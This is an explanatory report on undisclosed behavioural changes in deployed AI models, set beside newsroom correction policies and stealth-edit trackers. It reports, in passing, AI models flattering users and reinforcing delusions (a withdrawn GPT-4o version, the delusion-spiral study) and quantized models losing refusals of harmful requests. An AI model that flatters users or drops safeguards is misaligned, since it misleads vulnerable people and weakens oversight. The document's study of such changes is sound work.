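# Disclosure of Silent Behavioural Changes in Deployed AI Models

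## What can change in a deployed AI model while its name stays the same

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, can change how a model behaves after its release without changing its public name. The model runs on the company's servers, and people reach it through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. In both cases, the company controls everything that happens between question and answer, and users have no copy of an earlier version to compare with the current one.

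*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update in two ways. The main text describes a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users encounter and comes "without corresponding public disclosure". The table of terms is stricter, requiring the disclosure to link the change to a specific named version and an effective date. The stricter definition is more useful because a company that posts "we improved the model this month" has disclosed something, but outsiders still cannot work out which answers came from which version. This definition does not require bad intent, so a routine change made to save money qualifies if it materially affects the system's behaviour and outsiders cannot date it.

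### Snapshots and aliases

A family name, such as "GPT-5", labels a product line. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model and should not change. Its name usually includes a date, as in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. It is not always possible to tell an alias from a snapshot by its spelling. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot.

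Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese company DeepSeek served ten successive documented releases under the alias deepseek-chat over nineteen months.

OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes the alias chat-latest as a pointer to the model now used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the alias's recent updates to 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. A question sent to chat-latest on 1 November therefore reaches the October model, while the same question sent on 1 December reaches the November one. If the answers differ, the sender may well attribute the difference to chance, since these models vary from one run to the next anyway. The changelog entry for 24 November gives a date but does not name the new snapshot or describe how its behaviour differs. If behaviour changed materially, that entry would count as disclosure under the looser definition but not under the stricter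 one.

The behaviour behind a single alias can change greatly between two dates. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations between gpt-5-chat-latest and a simulated user who drifted into conspiracy theories or delusions. They ran these in early October 2025 and compared the results with an earlier benchmark's tests of the same alias in mid-August. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour (flattery, reinforcement of the delusion) as helpful behaviour (pushback, referral to outside help). In October, it showed roughly ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. These ratios are rough because there were only fourteen opening prompts, but chance is a poor explanation for the reversal, since a second alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, barely changed over the same period.

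### The weights

Re-pointing an alias replaces the whole model. Abraham and Bucknall sort smaller changes into model, system and surface layers.

The model layer consists of the weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine which word comes next. Companies first train a base model on a very large body of text, then train it further on chosen examples and ratings. This later stage, called post-training, shapes the model's tone, values and refusals. If it changed, a user would notice warmer or colder replies, a new readiness to take sides, or refusals of requests the model used to answer. The best-known case is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

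Quantization also changes the weights, storing them at lower precision so that the model is cheaper to run. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of small open models and storage formats. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A company that checks only quality after quantizing a model could therefore miss a drop in refusals. The largest models in the study had about seven billion parameters, well below commercial scale, and the study does not show that any major provider has lost refusals this way.

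### The surrounding system

A model snapshot does not fix everything that affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID will not change, but warns on the same page that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. After such a change, the model may seem to a user to have the same voice but follow different rules.

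The system prompt is the quickest of these parts to change. It contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina asked chatbots to rate from 0 to 100 the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim that mainstream biologists reject. At the end of October 2025, the web version of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave scores ranging from 10 to 92. Two weeks later its scores ranged from 70 to 75, with no documented change of version. The average score through the API was about 25 both times, which suggests that the change was in something around the model rather than in its weights. Musk had reposted a message about a system-prompt update on 7 November, but xAI issued no documentation that would establish the cause.

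Safety classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. When a company makes one stricter, users see more blocked replies or halted conversations. With GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI introduced monitoring that can halt an agent's conversation for review. Retrieval systems fetch documents for the model to read before it answers. When a company replaces the search index, the model gives the same kind of answer but cites different sources.

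Routing means sending a request to one of several models or settings, sometimes without telling the user. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) records that from 8 October 2026 Google routed requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google documented the substitution, but a program that still requested 3.7 would have kept running without edits or any warning.

Reasoning effort is the amount of intermediate work a model produces before its answer. Lowering it makes replies faster and, on hard questions, less thorough. It can also expose earlier changes to the weights. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained only on sound advice, even when three-quarters of the training material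 was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A provider that shortens reasoning to save money could therefore expose a tendency that had been in the weights for months, and an outsider would mistakenly date the change to when the reasoning was shortened.

Some changes are too small to warrant a notice. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that changing only the number of requests the server processed together altered the most likely next word on 1.0 per cent of prompts, mostly where two words were almost equally likely. The word "materially" in the definition is meant to exclude such cases.

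### The surface

A model with the same name can behave differently depending on the surface, meaning the application, website or API through which a person uses it. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o in the ChatGPT application and through the API endpoint that OpenAI provides for evaluating the chat model. It referred troubled users to outside help 40 times as often in the application as through the API. Scarso and colleagues found a larger difference in February 2026. Grok 4.1 Fast consistently rated the ethnonationalist claim 75 through the API, but thirteen of fifteen runs on the web returned a bare 0. The researchers interpret the zeros as a malfunction rather than a considered judgement, which seems right because Grok's reasoning variants gave moderate scores on the same website.

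A provider can also switch models in the middle of a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's router moves particularly sensitive exchanges to a reasoning model, and that outsiders have no way to test this at scale. To the user, the switch would appear as a shift in tone or pace partway through, or as advice in the app that differs from the advice another company's product gives using the same model.

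### Regression, value shift and framing shift

The layers describe only where a change happens. Three invented cases illustrate how a change can affect the model's answers.

A regression occurs when a model does a task worse than an earlier version did. For example, a shop owner pastes forty expenses into a model every month and asks for the total. In March the total is right. In April, under the same model name, the model leaves out two rows, an error that anyone can confirm with a calculator.

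A value shift is a change in the positions, priorities or refusals that a model expresses in response to the same questions. For example, a resident might ask whether the town should close its centre to cars, a question on which reasonable people disagree. The model's answer is yes in March, for the sake of clean air and children's safety, but no in April, because of the shops and the people who cannot walk far.

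In a framing shift, the model's stated position stays the same but its emphasis, wording, hedging or choice of sources changes. For example, both answers about the town centre could have ended with "it depends on the town". The framing would still have shifted if the April answer opened with shopkeepers' losses and left air quality to the last paragraph, replaced "studies find" with "supporters claim", and cited a retailers' association where the March answer cited a health agency.

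Shifts in a model's values or framing are harder to spot than regressions, which produce identifiable errors. Each answer would pass if read alone, so the change shows only when answers are compared, and few people keep old answers or ask the same question twice. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) illustrates how far standards can move. Two versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same research papers after being told that about 30 per cent of submissions are accepted and that their ratings should reflect this. Opus 4.6 accepted 92 per cent and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 per cent; nineteen papers went from acceptance to rejection and none went the other way. This change was not silent, because both versions have public names. If the same switch had happened behind an alias, each author would have received an ordinary-looking rejection.

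Measurement can miss a change in behaviour. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's experiments, the overall score across seven dimensions of behaviour did not move, although two of them shifted clearly. The kind of change also does not reveal its cause. Kadadekar's models stopped refusing some requests after compression, which counts as a value shift by the definition above, although nobody intended the compression to change the models' values.

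### Who is affected

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that ordinary users learn from experience when to trust a system and where it is weak, and that this knowledge becomes outdated when the system changes. They use the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot understand why the same input now gives a different output. They also warn against notifying users of every update, because this would overwhelm people with information they cannot use.

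Developers build products on models they do not control. *AI Assurance* (2026) illustrates the risk with a travel assistant told to list non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it occasionally ignores that instruction. The software reports no error, satisfaction scores start to dip, and weeks pass before anyone notices the pattern. Even fixing a fault in a model can cause similar problems for a product tuned to the old behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised developers who relied on image inputs to rerun their evaluations.

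Changes to a deployed model can make experiments hard to repeat. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, reports that Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice while the researchers were designing the test. In some categories, the newest version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. The researchers could report release dates for those versions, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports results that changed even under a fixed Claude ID for a dated snapshot. In June the model used its thinking step on 59 per cent of trials. When the researchers later tried to reproduce those results, the model used it on every trial in the configuration they ran.

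*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect measured on the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. A software fault could produce a string of exact zeros, even though the researchers checked their protocol and endpoint, so the paper goes too far in treating a silent update as the only plausible explanation. Outsiders would need OpenAI's records to determine the cause.

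An assessment describes a system on one date, which is a problem for regulators. In New York City, employers must commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year. Facchini tested how well such a result holds up over time, using a task in which models decided how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models in the September 2025 audit, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth, the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name, but its overall pattern of nine measured effects had changed. No single effect passed the strictest test, so the evidence for this change is the joint pattern across thousands of answers.

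Facchini distinguishes two possible causes of changed behaviour: version drift, where the provider serves the same model differently, and product drift, where the provider replaces it with another model. Answers alone cannot show which happened, and public documents do not settle the question either. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a review of 13 model developers and hosting companies, found none whose documentation lets an outsider connect a published safety evaluation to the system that users reach.

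## How news organisations mark corrections, and how unmarked edits are caught

News publishers faced a version of this problem long before AI companies did. A publisher can rewrite an article without changing its web address or headline, and a returning reader will probably not notice. Critics call it a stealth edit when a publisher changes a published article without a note. Outsiders can catch these edits more easily than changes to models, because everyone who opens an article normally sees the same text and anyone can save a copy. Newsrooms have written detailed rules on which changes need a note, and programmers have built tools that find changes made without one.

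### What each kind of note is for

A correction tells readers that a published fact was wrong. The Washington Post's policy, as of February 2020, requires one whenever editors substantively correct an article, headline, caption, graphic or video. *Telling the Story*, the Associated Press's public statement of standards, requires staff to label a correction as a correction and forbids them from describing the repair of a factual error as "minor edits" or "changes". The New York Times applies the same rule to mistakes that an editor spots seconds after publication, explaining that "there is no five-second rule" (quoted in the Concord Monitor, 2025).

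Reuters, a news agency whose clients trade on its stories, draws the most precise line between serious and trivial errors. The handbook policy in Reuters' *Criteria 6.5*, a document the agency filed with a fact-checkers' network, sorts errors by their effect on meaning. Nearly every wrong number requires a new version marked CORRECTED, as does a dropped word that reverses a sentence's meaning, such as the "not" in "found not guilty". A typing error gets a REFILE. Calling a vice president a senior vice president also requires a refile, while confusing a chief financial officer with a chief executive requires a correction. Editors who are unsure must use the correction. Even a refile has a line at the top describing what changed, so readers learn of spelling mistakes that another newsroom might fix without comment. If a story is too flawed to fix, Reuters withdraws it, gives the reason and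 says whether a replacement will follow.

A clarification covers text that was accurate but unclear. The Post also uses one when its reporters failed to ask someone for comment and added the response later, or when new reporting has changed the account of an event. An editor's note is for more serious problems, such as a correction that undermines a whole article or a serious ethical lapse, and a senior editor must approve it. The American broadcaster PBS, in *Issuing corrections*, allows either label for an oversight that is not a factual error, such as missing context, but asks producers to use them sparingly. When the Post circulated an earlier set of rules to its staff, Poynter (2013), the website of a journalism institute, argued for keeping only corrections and editor's notes, because too many forms would confuse the people who had to apply them.

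These rules handle misleading emphasis less well than a wrong number. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2020 that the New York Times typically publishes an editor's note when an article gives a false impression or when the paper failed to call someone for a response, and that such notes can take days or even months to appear. A wrong date is easy to establish, but when an article contains no false sentence, editors first have to agree that it misled people.

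The fourth kind of notice is the update stamp, a word such as "Updated" with a time, usually beside the original publication time. It shows that something changed but not what. Under the Post's policy, the time stamp is enough for ordinary revisions because it shows readers that the story is developing, and a further note is needed only when there is a particular reason for one.

### Where the note goes and what happens to the old text

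The BBC's policy, as of January 2018, is to add a note with the date of the change at the end of an article when editors correct a material inaccuracy. Small errors that don't affect the meaning, such as a misspelled name, are treated separately. The BBC later tightened its guidelines on serious breaches. According to its *Changes to the editorial guidelines following consultation*, the group Camera UK complained that online corrections took too long, and the BBC responded by adding "in a timely manner".

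In Britain, a press regulator can decide where a correction appears. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full*, in force since January 2025, requires member publishers to correct a significant inaccuracy promptly and "with due prominence". The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which enforces the code, explains in *Due Prominence in Digital Media* how it applies that phrase to errors in the body of an article. A footnote may be enough if the publisher has already amended the text. If the error is still there, IPSO may want the correction directly under the headline, so that readers see it first. If the publisher has deleted the whole article, IPSO will usually require a separate correction.

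A notice in any of these positions won't reach someone who read the article yesterday and has no reason to open it again. Saving Journalism's *What Happens When The NYT and The New Yorker Make Mistakes* accuses the New Yorker of swapping the wording and leaving a vague note at the end of articles after most of their readers have already seen them. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), whose members check public claims, addresses this problem more directly than most newsrooms. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* asks members to ensure, as far as possible, that users of the original see both the correction and the corrected version. Under the Post's rules, the newspaper sends a second phone alert if the first was wrong. The Associated Press asks client publications that printed an error to print the correction too.

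Newsrooms also disagree about whether a correction should repeat the error. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* notes that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal include the incorrect information so that readers can judge how much it mattered, while Reuters leaves it out unless the correction would make no sense without it. Repeating the error seems the better practice online, because the old claim may survive only in the note. The Associated Press overwrites the previous version of an online story. Reuters replaces the faulty story under the same story number, but any later update must take a new number so that the corrected version stays on clients' screens. Neither procedure lets an ordinary reader compare the original paragraph with the new one.

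Deleting a story is harder still, because nobody can recall the links and tweets that point to a web post, a problem news agencies didn't have before websites. When Reuters withdraws a story, it removes it from clients' desktop products and asks its online staff to take down each version from websites. However, Poynter (2011) reported that Reuters would begin leaving erroneous online posts in place with a notice.

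### The argument over routine edits

Editors have good reasons not to annotate every change. Articles improve after publication as reporters add quotations and new developments and editors fix sentences. The Signal, a Halifax news site, asked Canadian journalists about this around 2015. Shauna Snow-Capparelli, who co-chaired a national ethics committee, did not want "any barriers to being correct" and worried that people would hesitate to fix small mistakes if they had to explain each fix. Kathy English, then public editor of the Toronto Star, liked the idea of a public version history in principle, but the paper's publishing system could not produce one and the newsroom had other spending priorities. She thought the paper only needed to disclose changes that affected meaning. Jill Abramson, executive editor of the New York Times, had earlier called it unrealistic to keep an "immutable, permanent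 record" of everything the paper had done.

Readers object that news organisations decide for themselves which edits are routine. The New York Times told Saving Journalism that it regularly edits live articles and leaves a note only when the edits "involve an error". The newspaper makes that judgement in private and has an interest in the outcome. In October 2011 it reported that police had arrested hundreds of Occupy Wall Street protesters on the Brooklyn Bridge. The Signal recounts that the article's opening paragraph at first mentioned that officers had allowed the protesters onto the bridge. Within twenty minutes the newspaper had removed that detail, which appeared to shift the blame from the police to the marchers. In 2010 Politico removed, without explanation, a paragraph suggesting that a beat reporter would have been less likely than a freelancer to publish General Stanley McChrystal's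 damaging remarks, for fear of losing a source.

Some unmarked edits repair plain errors. iMediaEthics' *WaPo Fixes Factual Error Online, but Posts No Correction?* describes a case in which the Washington Post admitted a mistake to a reader, Glenn Merritt, and changed the story without posting a notice. Merritt pointed out that the paper's ombudsman had recently congratulated the staff on publishing fewer errors. A newsroom that counts its corrections will look more accurate each time it skips one. But a missing notice may simply reflect poor organisation. *How to handle online news corrections* describes newsrooms in which requests pile up because nobody has the job of dealing with them.

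The editors are right that small changes such as commas don't need a note, but few readers were complaining about those. After the Politico episode, Scott Rosenberg, a co-founder of the online magazine Salon, proposed that news sites publish every version of a story, as Wikipedia does, so that readers could compare them. Editors could then revise freely without writing a note each time. Rosenberg still thought corrections were necessary, and told The Signal that a newspaper that gets a big story badly wrong owes its readers more than a new version. He wrote a plugin that made revision histories public on sites using the WordPress publishing system, and predicted that the practice would become normal within a decade, but it didn't.

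### The Clinton email story

In July 2015 the New York Times wrongly reported that Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, was the subject of a criminal investigation over her email. The investigation was not criminal, and she was not its subject. CJR's *Why ‘diffing’ could make news organizations more transparent* (2015) gives the order of events.

The story went online on a Thursday night and ran on the front page of Friday's paper. About two hours after it went online, editors changed it so that Clinton was no longer the target, without adding a correction. On Friday the Justice Department issued a statement that conflicted with the paper's reporting. That afternoon, more than twelve hours after the change, the Times added a correction to the web version. On Saturday it removed the word "criminal" from the headline and opening paragraph, and on Sunday it ran two corrections in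 print.

During the gap, different readers saw different stories at the same web address. People who had read the article early on Thursday night believed that Clinton was under investigation, and nothing prompted them to look again. Those who opened it on Friday morning found the milder version, with no sign that it had replaced a stronger one. The editors had already decided by Thursday night that the original claim could not stand. They could have said so in a sentence while they established what went wrong, which can reasonably take time.

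Matt Purdy, an editor who had worked on the story, blamed its unnamed sources. Margaret Sullivan, the paper's public editor, was more concerned that the paper had changed the story without telling readers: "Just revising the story, and figuring out the corrections later, doesn't cut it." The Online News Association's ethics guide cites Sullivan for the principle that audiences deserve to know when a story has changed substantially.

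CJR and others could reconstruct the sequence because a website called NewsDiffs had been automatically saving versions of the article. Steve Rhodes, a reporter in Chicago, was startled by how much of the text had changed and suggested to Sullivan that the Times show such comparisons itself.

### How a diff tracker works

In programming, a diff is a list of the differences between two versions of a file. Jennifer 8. Lee, a former Times reporter who had noticed the Occupy edit, built NewsDiffs with the programmers Eric and Greg Price at a weekend event at MIT in June 2012. It first tracked changes to articles on the home pages of CNN and the New York Times, and later added the BBC, Politico and the Washington Post.

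A tracker first polls the news site, meaning it reloads pages on a schedule. Eric Price told Poynter (2012) that, at launch, NewsDiffs checked an article every fifteen minutes during the article's first day and every hour during its first week. The interval limits what the tracker can catch. If an editor publishes a mistake at 9.01 and removes it at 9.10, a tracker that loads the page at 9.00 and 9.15 will miss it.

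Next the program extracts the article from the page, so that it doesn't report a new advertisement or a different list of popular stories as an edit. Early trackers used separate instructions for each news site, which stopped working whenever the site changed its layout. Later ones use general software that estimates which part of a page is the article.

The program then saves the extracted text with the time of the visit and compares it with the last version it saved. It lines up the words that the two versions share and marks the rest as deleted or added. For the Clinton headline, it would mark "criminal" as deleted. It then displays both versions together. On NewsDiffs, additions appear in green and deletions in pink or red.

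A diff does not show which changes matter. Adding a comma and deleting the word "criminal" are both small edits, which is why CJR did not expect public diffs to replace corrections. Arthur Brisbane, Sullivan's predecessor at the Times, supported the idea but wanted a more selective record than NewsDiffs, because tracking every change could become cumbersome. Eric Price wanted to make the significant changes easier to find. He had also seen cases where an outlet did not apply a rule like the Times's five-second rule, but changed a fact that had been online only briefly and "didn't bother with corrections".

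In *Revisionista.PT*, Martins and Mourão (2020) looked for changes in copies of news pages held by Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive, and found that publishers do not always signal even the most significant ones. Working from an archive lets researchers study articles published before they built any software. But they depend on how often the archive saved a page, and they miss any edit that was made and then undone or replaced between two saved copies.

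NewsDiff, a tracker running today, goes back to polling. It monitors RSS feeds, the machine-readable lists in which news sites announce new articles. It extracts each article's text with one program, with a second as a fallback, then compares versions word by word and displays the differences like tracked changes in a document. A bot posts every change it classifies as non-trivial to Mastodon and similar networks, so people can follow the edits without visiting the site.

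Its predecessors have mostly failed for practical reasons. NewsDiff's developer lists three that are effectively abandoned. The original NewsDiffs is written in Python 2, an obsolete version of that programming language, and has not run for years. Diffengine, from about 2017, sent each version it found to the Internet Archive so that an independent copy would exist. NYTdiff, from about 2020, tracked New York Times headlines and summaries and posted pictures of the changes on social media. The developer blames changes in the services these programs relied on and outdated, unmaintained software components.

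These small projects had very little labour behind them. Price spent a few hours every few months on NewsDiffs, which ran on MIT's student servers. That was enough while the news sites and the software stayed the same, but a tracker that stops for a year cannot recover the versions it missed. News sites also use services that block automated visitors. When Poynter asked Price in 2012 whether publishers should release their own revision histories, he replied that this "would solve the whole problem". Volunteers would at least no longer have had to work out where the article text was on the page.

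### How common unmarked edits are

The largest count comes from *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, a study by Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues at Stony Brook University, which followed 17 news sites for nine months in 2022. Their software saved each article soon after publication and again at the end of the period, then compared the two copies. This method missed any edit that a publisher reversed before the second copy was saved.

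The results have several different denominators, and it is easy to mistake a share of changed paragraphs for a share of all news articles.

| Finding | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Text changed after publication | 27.39% | 608,723 articles |
| Page carries some notice of a change | 40.5% | 166,712 changed articles |
| Page carries an explicit note | under 5% | changed articles |
| Paragraph changes sentiment | 6.91% | changed paragraphs |
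| New paragraph does not follow from the old | 22.18% | sampled changed paragraphs, averaged across sites |
| Change is significant, judged by hand | about 10% | 850 sampled changed paragraphs, averaged across sites |

The first figure is fairly robust. Yahoo News supplied half of all the articles, but excluding it raises the share of changed articles only to about 30 per cent. The share varies much more between individual sites. The BBC and the Guardian changed half of their articles, while MarketWatch and The Blaze changed 8 per cent.

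The share with any notice is far less representative. Most of the notices the researchers counted are "technical", meaning a bare update stamp. Nine of the sites stamped more than 90 per cent of their changed articles, and six had no stamp that the researchers could find. The Daily Mail, with its large output and near-universal stamp, accounts for over two-fifths of articles with a notice, and Yahoo News accounts for about three-quarters of those without one. The combined 40.5 per cent therefore depends heavily on the habits of two publishers. The researchers were also generous to publishers in counting the Guardian's notice, which readers see only if they click on the article's time stamp.

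Tsoukaladelis and colleagues report only that at most 5 per cent of changed articles carried an explicit note, which they call a "proper" update. Weighting each site's rate by its number of changed articles gives about 2.6 per cent. CNN explained a quarter of its changed articles, and the New York Times 0.7 per cent.

Publishers did not necessarily conceal errors in the other 95 per cent or more, since most additions and rewordings need no note under the policies described above. A more useful figure would be the share of corrected errors that were marked as corrections, but the study does not separate errors from other changes. Its software may also have missed some notes, since it searched for set phrases in the first and last paragraphs. It found none among 3,721 changed BBC articles, although the BBC's policy is to add a dated note at the end for material inaccuracies. It seems more likely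 that the search missed notes than that the BBC made no such correction in nine months.

To measure sentiment, the researchers trained a language model on Twitter posts to label paragraphs as negative, neutral or positive, and it agreed with their own reading about 80 per cent of the time. The paper's reviewers reasonably doubted that such a tool could support findings this small. The model's errors must be similar in the two versions of a paragraph, because independent errors would have made about a third of all pairs appear to change. Even so, nobody can say how much of the 6.91 per cent is real. The shifts also show little sign of a general softening, since 2.26 per cent of changed paragraphs went from negative to neutral and 2.21 per cent went the other way.

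The measure of meaning is whether the new paragraph follows from the old one. The researchers used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to judge 500 pairs from each site, and read 50 pairs per site themselves. One New York Times pair fails the test because the article first said that Russian officials were moving people from Kherson to the western side of the Dnipro river, and later said the eastern side. A change from "howitzer cannons" to "howitzers" passes.

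The paper is inconsistent about the share of changed paragraphs that do not follow from their originals. The abstract gives "over 15%", the body gives 22.18 per cent, and another passage puts every site between 15 and 25 per cent. The paper's table contradicts that range, with rates from 12.8 per cent at The Blaze to 42 per cent at the cable channel OAN. The 22.18 per cent is the unweighted average of the 17 sites' rates, and the researchers' own reading produced almost the same average, 22.1 per cent. The abstract's figure is best read as a loose lower bound.

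An edit can fail the test without being improper, because a paragraph that gains a true and useful fact no longer follows from its earlier version. When the researchers sorted their hand-read pairs by the size of the change, they judged about 59 per cent equivalent and about 10 per cent significant, averaging across sites. The rest were minor, ambiguous or routine updates, such as adding the winner to a list of award nominees. The 10 per cent figure probably comes closest to measuring the stealth edits readers object to, though it is based on only 50 paragraphs from each site.

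Most changes came within a couple of days of publication, but later changes were at least as substantial. In articles that changed within two days, 18 per cent of paragraphs did not follow from the original, compared with 22 per cent in articles that changed later. In one case, the New York Times removed three paragraphs from an explanation of interest rates about two months after publishing it, and the only sign of the edit was a new time stamp.

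The study's leading example is a New York Times article of May 2022 about Elon Musk's childhood in South Africa. Days after publication, editors added nuance and other viewpoints to several critical passages. The researchers say a later correction dealt with other matters, such as a misspelled name. If nothing in the original passages was false, the usual rules would not have required a correction for the change of tone. Even so, people who read the article on different days could have formed different views of Musk. The researchers believe such edits split the public's understanding of events. Their reviewers thought the paper overstated this danger because the researchers had not established which kinds of edit confuse readers. The researchers left experiments with readers to future work.

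## How AI companies name versions and announce updates

AI companies announce changes to their models on separate web pages that most users have no reason to visit. OpenAI keeps three: release notes for its models, release notes for the ChatGPT application and a changelog for developers. On such pages, companies give exact dates for launches, price changes and retirements, but they are much less consistent about describing changes in an existing model's behaviour.

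### Names that stay fixed and names that move

Anthropic makes the firmest promise about names. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, it has given each release a single undated ID and promised not to change the weights or configuration behind that ID. An updated model gets a new ID. Previously, under the 2025 rule in Anthropic's *Models overview*, undated names were aliases that moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. Some older names still follow that rule. Abraham and Bucknall confuse the two kinds of name, giving claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage and treating IDs of that generation as fixed in another.

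The promise does not cover the infrastructure around the model. Anthropic tells customers that if they notice an unexpected difference under an unchanged ID, the most likely cause is an update to this infrastructure, but customers may have no way to find out when the update happened. In Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the entries from late July to early September 2026 cover launches, prices, request formats and retirements, including details as small as the number of an error code, but none describes a change in how an existing model behaves.

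Google divides the names of its Gemini models into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It says its stable models "usually don't change", which is a weaker promise than Anthropic's. A "latest" name moves to each new release, which may be a preview or an experimental model, and Google gives two weeks' notice by email. People who use a product built on the model don't get that email. On Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, Google points an auto-updated alias only at the latest stable model and publishes a table showing which one that is.

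OpenAI's best alias notices are very clear. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI moved gpt-realtime-mini to the snapshot dated 2025-12-15 and told developers that they could keep the previous version by requesting the one dated 2025-10-06. The notices about chat-latest are much vaguer, and OpenAI has also changed what this alias means. In June 2026 the alias pointed to the latest "Instant" model, the line that ChatGPT uses for quick replies, but in August it pointed to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI did not announce a new rule and only changed the description in an otherwise routine entry.

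Abraham and Bucknall report that, according to DeepSeek's changelog, the company kept the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder for backward compatibility when it upgraded both to DeepSeek V2.5, so software that used the old names kept working. xAI offers versioned names in its API and publishes safety results for its models. In the model card for Grok 4.1, which describes the model and its tests, xAI corrected an error in its earlier reporting. However, its cards refer to a family of models rather than a particular snapshot.

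### Behaviour changes in OpenAI's release notes

In May 2025, after withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to its models. Its earlier release notes sometimes gave little detail. The 5 November 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes* is a single sentence announcing that GPT-4o mini had changed for certain users. Three months earlier, OpenAI had opened an entry with the joke "Bug fixes and performance improvements". OpenAI added that it would "like to tell you exactly how the model responses are different", but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem.

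The notes have improved since then. Between the promise and August 2026, they contain nine entries about changes to a model or voice feature that people were already using. This count excludes launches and retirements, as well as revisions to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

OpenAI's entry for 10 February 2026 is typical of the vaguer ones. It describes an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that "improves response style and quality", with a tone that is "more measured and grounded". A reader cannot tell whether the model became less sympathetic or just less excitable. The entry for 16 March is much clearer. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant would use less "teaser-style phrasing" and gave examples, including "You'll never believe…". Anyone with saved answers could count such phrases before and after that date.

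In an entry dated 3 October 2025, OpenAI disclosed a more serious change. It had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of mental and emotional distress and to point people to crisis services. This probably accounts for much of the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues measured in gpt-5-chat-latest between August and October. OpenAI disclosed the change only for ChatGPT, and its API changelog entries for October do not mention the gpt-5-chat-latest alias.

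By its own account, OpenAI fell short of the promise at least twice. On 6 June 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini because its monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of replies, but the notes contain no entry for that deployment, so anyone relying on them would have learned of the change only when OpenAI reversed it.

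The other case concerns how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works on a question before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the Light and Standard settings because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake. It disclosed both changes on 4 February, when it restored Extended. For 25 days, people who had asked for longer reasoning got less of it, with no warning in the release notes. In its eventual notice, OpenAI usefully dated each change and separated the deliberate ones from the accident, but it didn't say how large any of them were.

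Some later notes specify more clearly who gets a change. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an independent feed of OpenAI's announcements, includes a 29 October 2026 notice that the company was making GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on the Free and Go plans and for those not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers would get the change only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limits. These details matter because "GPT-6" refers to more than one model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus subscribers chat with GPT-6 Sol and Free users with GPT-6 Luna. When checked on 30 October, that page's entries for 29 October included two identical ones about usage allowances but did not mention the change in flattery.

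Developers often have to read more than one page to work out what an update changed. For the updates of 10 February and 16 March 2026, OpenAI's model notes describe the new tone, while the API changelog records only that an alias now points to ChatGPT's latest model. Neither page names the snapshot. OpenAI's 3 February notice was more helpful. It reported that GPT-5.2 was running about 40 per cent faster in the API and that the weights had not changed, so developers who saw odd behaviour that week could rule out a change in weights.

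### Retirements and the surviving record

Companies are most exact about retirements. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice, given on that page and by email to customers using the model. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. OpenAI's notice periods vary more. It gave developers six months to move off four transcription models, but confirmed the date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT only 15 days ahead.

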